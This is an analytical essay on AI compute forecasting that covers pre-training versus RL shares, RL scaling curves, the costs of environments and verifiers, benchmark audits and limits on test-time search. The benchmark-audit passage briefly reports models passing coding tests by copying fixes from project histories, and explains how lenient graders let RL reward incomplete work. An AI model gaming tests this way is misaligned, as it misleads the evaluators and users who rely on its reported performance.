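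Pope guessed all of his inputs, but his conclusion still holds if the split changes. With shares of 3:1:2, pre-training gets one and a half times as much as serving, and the model trains on about 150 times the classic amount. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures also suggest that such extremes can be worthwhile. They calculate that a developer can make a model about five times smaller with no loss of performance by using about 16 times more training compute. This means training on about 80 times more tokens, or 400 times more tokens per parameter.

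A forecaster who infers model size from training compute could therefore be badly wrong. Pope's model would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train. Under the classic rule, a run of that size implies a trillion active parameters, which is ten times too many. The forecaster would then overestimate the compute needed per answer by the same factor and underestimate how many copies a given fleet of chips could run.

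### When the best split changes with the budget

If returns to each kind of compute are logarithmic, the best split between them stays the same at every scale, so a company with 100 times more compute should use 100 times more of each kind. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argues that if pre-training and RL scale differently, the best ratio between them will rise or fall without limit as compute grows.

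The best split between pre-training and RL changes with scale if their returns follow different powers, but not if they only have different slopes in the logarithmic formula. Suppose a model's error is A/Tᵅ + B/Rᵝ, where pre-training compute T reduces the first part and RL compute R reduces the second. The best amount of RL then grows in proportion to T raised to the power (1 + α)/(1 + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it grows 3,500-fold when pre-training grows a thousandfold. RL's share grows even though its returns are weaker, because pre-training shrinks its part of the error faster and most of the remaining error is the part that RL reduces. If the two inputs instead added separate gains, T⁰·³ + R⁰·¹, the best amount of RL would grow only about 215-fold for the same increase in pre-training. Whether RL's share grows or shrinks therefore depends on the choice of formula, which existing data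 barely constrain.

Two recent papers that model the stages together also find that the best split of compute changes with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law to small models, one family of which has 20 million parameters, and finds that RL should take a growing share as total compute rises. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model that also includes supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate worked examples). In this model, pre-training gets the largest share, and RL's share first rises with the budget and then falls. Better pre-training also increases the fraction of later compute that should go to RL, which contradicts the assumption of separable returns. Neither result comes from a model near the frontier, so the turning point in RL's share in the second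 paper could lie at almost any real budget.

Nesov doubts that developers will follow the drift all the way, because RL in specialised environments can teach skills that ordinary text does not contain. He suggests that a developer might give RL 70 per cent of compute to teach those skills, even if the abilities that both methods can teach would justify only 5 per cent. He also expects natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pre-training, which would push more compute into RL regardless of the earlier slopes.

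### How much a model can learn from one reward

Ord links RL's weak returns to a shortage of information, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) quantifies this argument. In pre-training, the model learns the correct next token at every position. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a model well into training can already predict most text, so each token provides only about 3 new bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model gets one result after an entire rollout. That result carries 1 bit if success and failure were equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per rollout.

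A trillion tokens of pre-training offer about 3 trillion bits. A trillion tokens of RL, in rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, produce 100 million results and therefore at most 100 million bits. The gap is 30,000-fold per token and 40,000-fold per FLOP, since RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6. With million-token rollouts, a reasonable guess for long software tasks according to the essay, the gap per FLOP is 4 million-fold.

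These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in a page of text is about wording that doesn't affect whether a model can solve a problem. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that k attempts at a prompt provide at most k bits of reward, but that the reward cleanly separates this signal from the noise. A model that imitates a written solution also has to learn its incidental details.

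*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes the same point from experience with training. RL can produce large gains in as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pre-training. Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides an error signal at every token. If the number of bits determined the outcome, imitation should work much better. The post describes its explanation as speculative and offers no measurements of its own.

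It still accepts that the shortage of bits limits RL to small changes in an already strong model. RL could not teach a language from scratch, because almost every attempt would fail and provide almost no information. Developers therefore add mid-training before RL, using next-token prediction on examples that resemble the RL tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Part of the improvement seen during RL thus depends on mid-training compute, which a forecaster would record in another category.

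The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay suggests that scarce information will make the gains from RL narrow. RL may make a model excellent at the tasks its developer chose but improve it little at others, whereas pre-training improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. If so, benchmarks close to the RL tasks would overstate general progress, and a substitution rate measured on them would be too favourable to RL.

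Information per FLOP can explain RL's flatter slope only if it falls as RL grows. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, its contribution would be b log(R/10,000), which equals b log R minus a constant. This would lower the whole curve without changing the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Longer rollouts would make performance rise more slowly with compute. In DeepSeek's work on R1, responses grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If rollout length is proportional to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute gives only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then improves it half as much as it would with rollouts of constant length.

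That would account for much of the gap, since Ord's rates make RL's slope a third of pre-training's. Success rates close to 100 per cent and repeated practice on too few tasks could also reduce what the model learns from each FLOP, but a developer can counter both with harder and more varied tasks. The developer can also partly control rollout length. If holding length constant doubled b, the ratio of the shares would change from 3:1:2 to 3:2:2, and RL's share would rise from 17 to 29 per cent. But harder tasks usually need longer reasoning, so a developer may be unable to hold length constant while training for them.

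## Experiments on reinforcement learning, environments and verifiers

Experiments suggest that the value of RL compute depends a lot on whether a developer uses it for more attempts at the same tasks, longer attempts, new tasks or more careful scoring. A single substitution rate for all RL compute leaves out these differences.

### What one RL step costs

In each RL step, the model generates several rollouts for each prompt in a batch. GRPO, a common method, compares each rollout's score with the average for its prompt, then makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the rollouts for a prompt pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used compute.

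Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million prompts, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 160 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL run takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. If RL achieves a third of pre-training's utilisation, it takes about 6 per cent as many chip-hours.

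The 8 FLOP cover only the model being trained. Many recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting model over each rollout to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it, which adds 2 FLOP. PPO, an older method, often trains a second network of the same size to predict scores. That adds at least 6 more, bringing the total to at least 16 FLOP, or twice the usual figure.

Utilisation may also be worse than a third of pre-training's. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran most of the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* on 80 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, with 64 generating rollouts and 16 updating the model. Generation needs a third as much arithmetic as the update but had four times as many chips, so each generating chip did about a twelfth as much arithmetic per hour as each updating chip. A thousand steps took around 1,500 GPU-hours. Even if all 768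 rollouts in every step had reached the limit of about 14,000 tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model would have used only about 5 per cent of the chips' peak throughput. If the 100-billion-parameter model did no better, and pre-training ran at 40 per cent, RL would take 17 per cent as many chip-hours as pre-training.

The environments are ordinary programs that can run on ordinary processors, so their work never enters the FLOP count. It can still hold up the GPUs. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, timed these delays in four kinds of task. A maths rollout with a Python tool waited less than 4 seconds for its environment and verifier. A software-engineering rollout called its environment 18 times at 6.3 seconds a call, then waited another 41 seconds for tests, or about two and a half minutes in all. Accelerator utilisation fell from 61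 per cent on maths to 38 per cent on software, and the share of failed rollouts rose from 7 to 19 per cent. (These utilisation figures are too high to be shares of peak arithmetic, and probably record how much of the time the chips were busy.)

With those software delays, the 16 million rollouts in the example would need about 690,000 hours of environment and test time, compared with roughly 270,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 13 per cent utilisation. An hour on a few CPU cores costs far less than an hour on a GPU, but a developer still needs enough machines to run thousands of environments at once.

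### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether short RL runs can predict long ones. They trained mainly on about 52,000 maths problems with answers that a program can check, and held back another 1,000. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the held-back problems 16 times. Its average pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

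R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is RL compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. These are the fitted values for four of the runs:

| Run | M, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
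| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

With the standard recipe, increasing compute from a third of M to three times M takes the model from 11 to 89 per cent of its possible gain. Another ninefold increase can add at most the remaining 11 per cent. The logarithmic returns assumed in the previous section are therefore reasonable near the middle of the curve but much too high towards the end.

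The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and accurately predicted the second. But the fitted values imply that the model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98 per cent by the end, so the line they were predicting was nearly flat. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, still did badly when fitted to the same half of the run, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem.

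*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most academic budgets. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and less so in coding and planning. Neither formula gives much support for forecasting the effect of ten times more RL.

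What raises the ceiling is less clear, because two sets of tests by Khatri and colleagues gave conflicting results. In the first, they started from a basic recipe and changed one thing at a time. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and replacing the loss function (the formula that turns scores into updates) also raised it a lot. In the second, they combined the best choices and removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings stayed within the 2-point margin of error, and most removals only slowed the approach. For example, the model reached about the same level with the older loss function, but more slowly, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77.

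These fixes may prevent failures that would otherwise stop a run early, and several of them may prevent the same failure. Other choices, such as how the software rescales scores before an update, affected only speed in both sets of tests. Running generation and training at the same time also mostly improved speed, because fewer chips sat idle.

Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling even with the good recipe. However, the run with longer rollouts and the run with larger batches each needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which is further evidence against treating the gains from pre-training and RL as separate.

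All of these ceilings apply to a fixed set of problems. One pass over the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000-GPU-hour run went through them roughly ten times, and by then the standard recipe had made 97 per cent of its possible gain. The experiments don't show how far the ceiling would have moved if Khatri and colleagues had kept adding new problems.

### New environments or more attempts

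He and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths, software engineering, websites and app use, varying the number of environments, the number of tasks, or the number of rollouts per task in each environment. Two environments counted as different if they had different tools, stored different kinds of information, responded differently to commands or scored work differently. For example, a new maths problem with the same Python tool counted as a new task in an existing environment.

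He and colleagues measured error as L = −log(success rate) and fitted L = K·D⁻ᵅ + L∞, where D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts and L∞ is the error that remains however large D becomes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths, the exponent α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments would remove about 25 per cent of the reducible error (the part above L∞), compared with 16 per cent for tasks and 7 per cent for rollouts. Halving the reducible error would take about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks or 550 times as many rollouts. They report the same ranking of environments, tasks and rollouts in all 21 combinations of model, method and domain that they tried.

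Their most direct experiment kept compute and the number of environments the same. A model trained on 64 variants of one code repository solved 18 per cent of tasks from repositories it had never seen, while one trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26 per cent. Changing only the content of an environment, such as its starting state, helped very little. Adding more tasks also helped little when there were few environments.

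He and colleagues then replaced some of the real material with generated material. They define a discount κ so that a real amount Dr and a generated amount Ds together count as Dr + κDs. With equal amounts of each, the best generator of environments had a κ of 0.71, so 100 generated environments were worth 71 real ones. Generated tasks were worth 51 to 57 per cent of real ones, and generated rollouts 31 to 42 per cent. Performance dropped 5 per cent below that of real data alone when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one, and when generated rollouts did so by about 1.4 to one. They suggest this is because a generated environment has to work as a program, whereas nothing outside the model corrects a generated rollout.

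The order is more reliable than the exact numbers. In He and colleagues' setup runs, going from 64 to 128 environments raised success from 28.1 to 30.4 per cent, but the next two doublings added only 0.8 and 0.3 points. With an exponent of 0.41, each doubling should reduce L by three-quarters as much as the one before. In these runs the ratio was about a third, although differences this small are close to the noise.

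The reported compute is also hard to reconcile with the experimental design. He et al. report about 61,000 H100-hours in total, of which 32,000 went to the 324 runs in the main experiments, an average of 99 H100-hours per run. Each run consisted of 1,000 updates with 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths, where rollouts averaged 2,600 tokens, a run would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take an H100 about 95 hours even at its peak rate throughout. Software rollouts were four times as long. Either the runs were smaller than described or they used several times more compute than reported.

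The rule He and colleagues give for dividing a budget has a more basic problem. Under it, the best number of environments grows as compute to the power 0.34, tasks as 0.27, rollouts as 0.13 and model size as 0.26. A developer with 32 times the budget would then buy at most 3.2 times as much of any input. Since the study assumes that cost rises in proportion to quantity, most of the extra money would go unspent. The study's own equations imply that the inputs with the flattest returns should grow fastest, which reverses the order of environments, tasks and rollouts. The study is useful evidence that variety matters, but its growth rates are unsuitable for forecasting.

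Other work also suggests that variety in environments matters. *SPADE* (2026) reports that Endless Terminals used a program to generate 3,255 command-line tasks, and that training with a simple RL method brought substantial gains as the number of environments grew. These gains carried over to a separate benchmark. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers one RL study with 400 environments and another with more than 1,000. It concludes that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of environments but soon levels off unless the environments are also diverse.

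*EnvHarness* (2026) compares equal numbers of real and generated software environments. The model extracts reusable written skills from each environment without any change to its weights, so the comparison tests the environments but not RL. The model scored 52.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, with skills from the real environments and 50.4 per cent with skills from the generated ones. The gap is about nine tasks and could be chance. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds variety in the harness, the software through which a model receives tools and instructions. Most studies keep the harness fixed, so a model may learn habits that work only with that one.

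### Building tasks and verifiers

For maths, a verifier can be a short program that checks whether the final answer matches the known one. For code, developers usually rely on tests. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe how the SWE-rebench project created programming tasks automatically. It started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories and kept those that had a clear description and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project. Software ran the tests before and after the original programmer's fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand and the fix made every failing test pass without breaking anything else. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the proposed changes.

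A developer can get more tasks from the same repositories by having a model insert bugs and keeping the bugs that make an existing test fail. Even so, such pipelines yield only tens of thousands of tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. The example campaign at the start of this section has a million prompts, so if it had only those tasks, it would have to use each one about 40 times.

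Developers can't check work such as a tax return or a medical summary by running a test. Instead, contractors with the relevant expertise write the task and a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain. A judge model then marks each rollout against the rubric. Developers can also train a reward model to score new answers, using examples that people have compared or graded. After training, they use many of the same verifiers to pick the best of several answers.

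A judge as large as the model being trained increases the compute for RL from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token if it only reads the rollouts, and to 12 if it also writes an assessment as long as the rollout. The extra compute may be worthwhile. He and colleagues found that scoring intermediate steps as well as the result gave the same benefit as using 1.4 to 2.1 times as many rollouts.

Labour is often the larger expense. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of a commercial website for training agents costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At the $2.50 an hour that He and colleagues assume for an H100, one site costs the same as 8,000 GPU-hours, though developers can reuse it for later models. The effort of building environments also varies widely. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) lists collections that average from 127 to 4,557 lines of code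 per environment, though it describes code length as only a rough guide to the engineering involved.

### How often the graders are wrong

OpenAI has audited two well-known sets of programming tasks, both built from real code changes and their tests, much as training tasks are. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems kept from an earlier screening, in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16 per cent of the whole set is faulty.

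In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task's tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

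SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which investigator agents and five engineers per task then checked separately. The agent review, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4 per cent of the full set broken, and the engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum writer who checked the whole set independently estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because a broken task can still be solvable. One model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, which would be impossible if 30 per cent could not be passed.

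The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of Pro tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent, so automated review may miss many of the errors that let bad work through. Models can also pass without doing the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

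OpenAI audited benchmarks and did not measure the effect of training on such tasks, but the way RL uses scores gives a rough idea of it. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects a fraction f of correct rollouts and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones. If the model's true success rate is p, the average score is g + p(1 − f − g). With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, a real improvement raises the average score by only 70 per cent as much as it would with an error-free verifier. Since the noise stays about the same size, the developer needs about twice as many rollouts (1/0.7²) to detect the improvement equally well. Random errors of this size would waste compute without changing what the model learns.

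The errors the audits found are systematic. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, all 16 rollouts fail and the compute for them is wasted. If a model can guess the required function name from memory, RL rewards the guess. If a lenient test accepts an incomplete fix, RL makes incomplete fixes more common, and more compute makes the problem worse. Faulty graders can also lower the highest score a model can reach. If 30 per cent of tasks reject all correct answers, a model that could solve every task would score 70 per cent, and a forecaster could mistake this for a limit of RL.

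### When tasks run out before chips

Whether a developer should buy tasks or chips depends on their prices and on how much the model can still learn from its existing tasks. In the example campaign, one pass over a task is 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, which take about a quarter of an H100-hour, or 70 cents at $2.50 an hour. Ten passes, about the point where the small model's curve had flattened, cost $7.

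By comparison, He and colleagues put the cost of generating a task at 18 cents and an environment at $4.10. If such tasks have reliable verifiers, a developer can make a new one for less than the compute cost of a single pass over an old one, and chips remain the limit. Tasks that need experts cost far more. Suppose an engineer spends two hours on a task and five reviewers spend half an hour each, all at $100 an hour. The task then costs $450, over 60 times the cost of the compute for ten passes. Spreading that cost over several models narrows the gap, but hiring and training the experts also takes time, which extra spending can only partly reduce.

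With rollouts of a million tokens, compute becomes the larger expense again, because ten passes over the same task cost about $700 even if utilisation does not fall. Tasks and verifiers are therefore most likely to be the limiting input where rollouts are fairly short, only experts can judge the work, and the model has already practised repeatedly on the available tasks. A forecast in which RL compute grows tenfold under those conditions should also assume a matching supply of new, well-graded tasks. Otherwise, much of the added compute will bring little improvement.

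## Experiments on test-time search

How much test-time search improves a model's answers depends on the search method and, as with RL, on how well a verifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### What each method costs in tokens

Besides reasoning for longer, a model can make several independent attempts and submit either the most common answer (majority voting) or the one a verifier scores highest (best-of-N).

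Tree search guides a model's solution while the model is still writing it. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes beam search, in which the model keeps N partial solutions and writes up to W continuations of each. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, picks the best N to continue, and the cycle repeats for up to D steps. *LATTS* (2025) also covers lookahead, in which the model writes a few steps further along each branch before the verifier scores it. Each step of lookahead adds about as many tokens as plain beam search uses in total. An agent instead runs a command, reads the result and revises its work, often over many turns.

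The table shows four ways to use 160,000 generated tokens on one question. The last column gives the number of tokens the model must produce one after another, which sets the minimum waiting time.

| Method | Example | Tokens generated | Tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | One chain of 160,000 tokens | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Independent attempts | 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens | 160,000 | 10,000 |
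| Beam search | N = 4, W = 4, 20 steps of 500 tokens | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent | 80 turns of 2,000 tokens | 160,000 | 160,000, plus waits for tools |

Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text grows, so two methods that generate the same number of tokens can use different amounts of compute. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates the FLOP per token as 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far). For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the single long chain takes about three times as many FLOP as the 16 short attempts.

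Agents also use compute to process their input. If the software doesn't store the model's intermediate calculations from earlier turns, the agent in the table reprocesses its whole history each turn, for a total of about 6.3 million tokens, excluding tool output. Storing those calculations avoids most of this reprocessing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that longer reasoning gave a 32-billion-parameter model more accuracy per token than voting did on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. But voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

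### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a probability p of success, and p is 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success and 100 attempts give 99 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, 100 attempts give under 10 per cent. Reaching a 90 per cent chance takes about 2.3/p attempts, which is about 45 when p is 5 per cent and 2,300 when p is 0.1 per cent.

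Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues made the main early measurements of it, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. With five attempts per bug, that model fixed 29.6 per cent of the bugs for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for $51 with one attempt per bug. These figures assume that the user can run the tests used for scoring.

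If every bug had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed nearly 99 per cent of them. The actual gain was much smaller because the chance varies between bugs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same effect on MATH, a larger set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27 per cent of the time on average. Putting that average into the formula gives 96 per cent coverage after ten attempts, but using the model's measured success rate on each problem gives 61 per cent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

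For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average failure rate over many problems falls more slowly, following a power law. The easy problems are soon solved, and most of those left have a very small chance of being solved on any one attempt. If the unsolved share falls as k to the power −0.3, where k is the number of attempts, halving it takes ten times as many attempts.

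Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from switching to a second model. Iyengar calculates that splitting attempts between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would have added 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6. Repeated runs of one model also tend to solve the same problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard maths problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the expected total would have been 11.

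### Why selection sets a ceiling

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt is correct. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent by going from 100 attempts to 10,000. When they used voting or reward models to pick an answer, the extra attempts barely improved accuracy, with the largest gain being from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

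Voting selects the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that voting is right falls to zero as the number of attempts grows. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a single attempt is more likely to be right than a vote over a thousand attempts.

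A verifier can pick out a rarer correct answer, but its mistakes also impose a limit. Suppose it accepts a fraction t of correct attempts and a fraction g of wrong ones, and the system submits an accepted attempt at random. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and the verifier accepts any given attempt with probability s = tp + g(1 − p). Iyengar shows that k attempts lead to a correct submission with probability

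(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, approaches 1 as k grows. But a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, does not change with k. The next table uses p = 5 per cent and t = 90 per cent.

| Attempts | At least one correct | Correct submission, g = 2% | Correct submission, g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
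| 10 | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70% | 32% |

The ceiling is lower on harder problems, which are the ones where a weak model most needs search. If p is 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the verifier that accepts 2 per cent of wrong attempts can raise the success rate to only 18 per cent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set to judge which solutions were really correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, even the solutions that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could bring these models up to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. When Stroebl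 and colleagues also included a penalty for submitting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free.

Iyengar's newer measurements seem to show the opposite. The tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 per cent of GPT-4o's. Both findings can be true because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing but also rarer. If Vicuna solves 10 per cent of tasks and GPT-4o solves 85 per cent, about 88 per cent of Vicuna's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 95 per cent of GPT-4o's. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that a verifier's error rate will stay the same for the next model.

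Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500 and GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and taking the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of using one call changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, majority voting added 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

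Strict checking can lower the success rate when the model makes few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt through a judge cut the share of fixed bugs from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected good fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead.

Ceilings also affect extrapolation. A power law that Iyengar fitted to small numbers of attempts and projected to 8,192 missed by an average of 7.6 points, while the formula missed by 1.9. That test used a simulated verifier. With real program tests, the formula's advantage shrank to about half a point, and for best-of-N selection on SWE-bench Verified, the power law did better. Most of the data also come from models far behind today's best.

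### Choosing the method for the problem

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) showed that a fixed amount of test-time compute improves accuracy more when the method suits the question's difficulty. The researchers sorted MATH questions into five levels of difficulty for a version of Google's PaLM 2 and chose the best method for each level. Revising an answer in sequence worked well on easy questions, while hard ones gained more from fresh attempts or tree search. Choosing the method by difficulty could match best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the compute. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and did not count the compute those attempts used.

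They also compared the small model plus search with a model 14 times larger that answered directly, at equal total compute. The result depends on how much people use the model. Let X be the number of pre-training tokens and Y the number that the larger model generates over its lifetime. Under the 6N and 2N rules, the smaller model can generate 14 + 39X/Y times as many tokens per question as the larger one. That is about 400 times as many if Y is a tenth of X, 53 times if X and Y are equal, as Pope guessed, and 18 times if Y is ten times X.

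Search was often the better choice on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest ones it helped very little, and a larger model was more useful. This agrees with the coverage results, since repeating an attempt helps little when p is close to zero.

Later experiments have had more mixed results. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and found that no method was consistently best. With beam search, scores stayed flat or fell as the number of beams grew. Their version used no verifier and kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. Beam search can work much better with a process reward model. According to *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), this combination brought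 a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to roughly the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one on three maths datasets.

The value of long reasoning also varies by model. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45 per cent of its longer attempts and 22 per cent of its shorter ones, while DeepSeek's R1 was right in 48 per cent of its longer attempts and 61 per cent of its shorter ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the RL methods used to train the models. The longer attempts happened to run long, perhaps sometimes because the model had failed to find a solution, so the comparison does not show that a larger token allowance harms R1.

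### How many Erdős problems can GPT-6 Astra solve?

A proof checker nearly removes the ceiling on selection, because it accepts almost no wrong answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and four other models solved none.

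A pricing problem turned this into a small experiment on budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for it at the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom then counted only the solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which ruled out a disproof of problem 1 at $405. The same run therefore produced two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. (The software also told Astra that it had more money left than it did, so it might have paced itself differently under a true $300 limit.)

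Further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings brought the total to five problems. The table covers all attempts on those five.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

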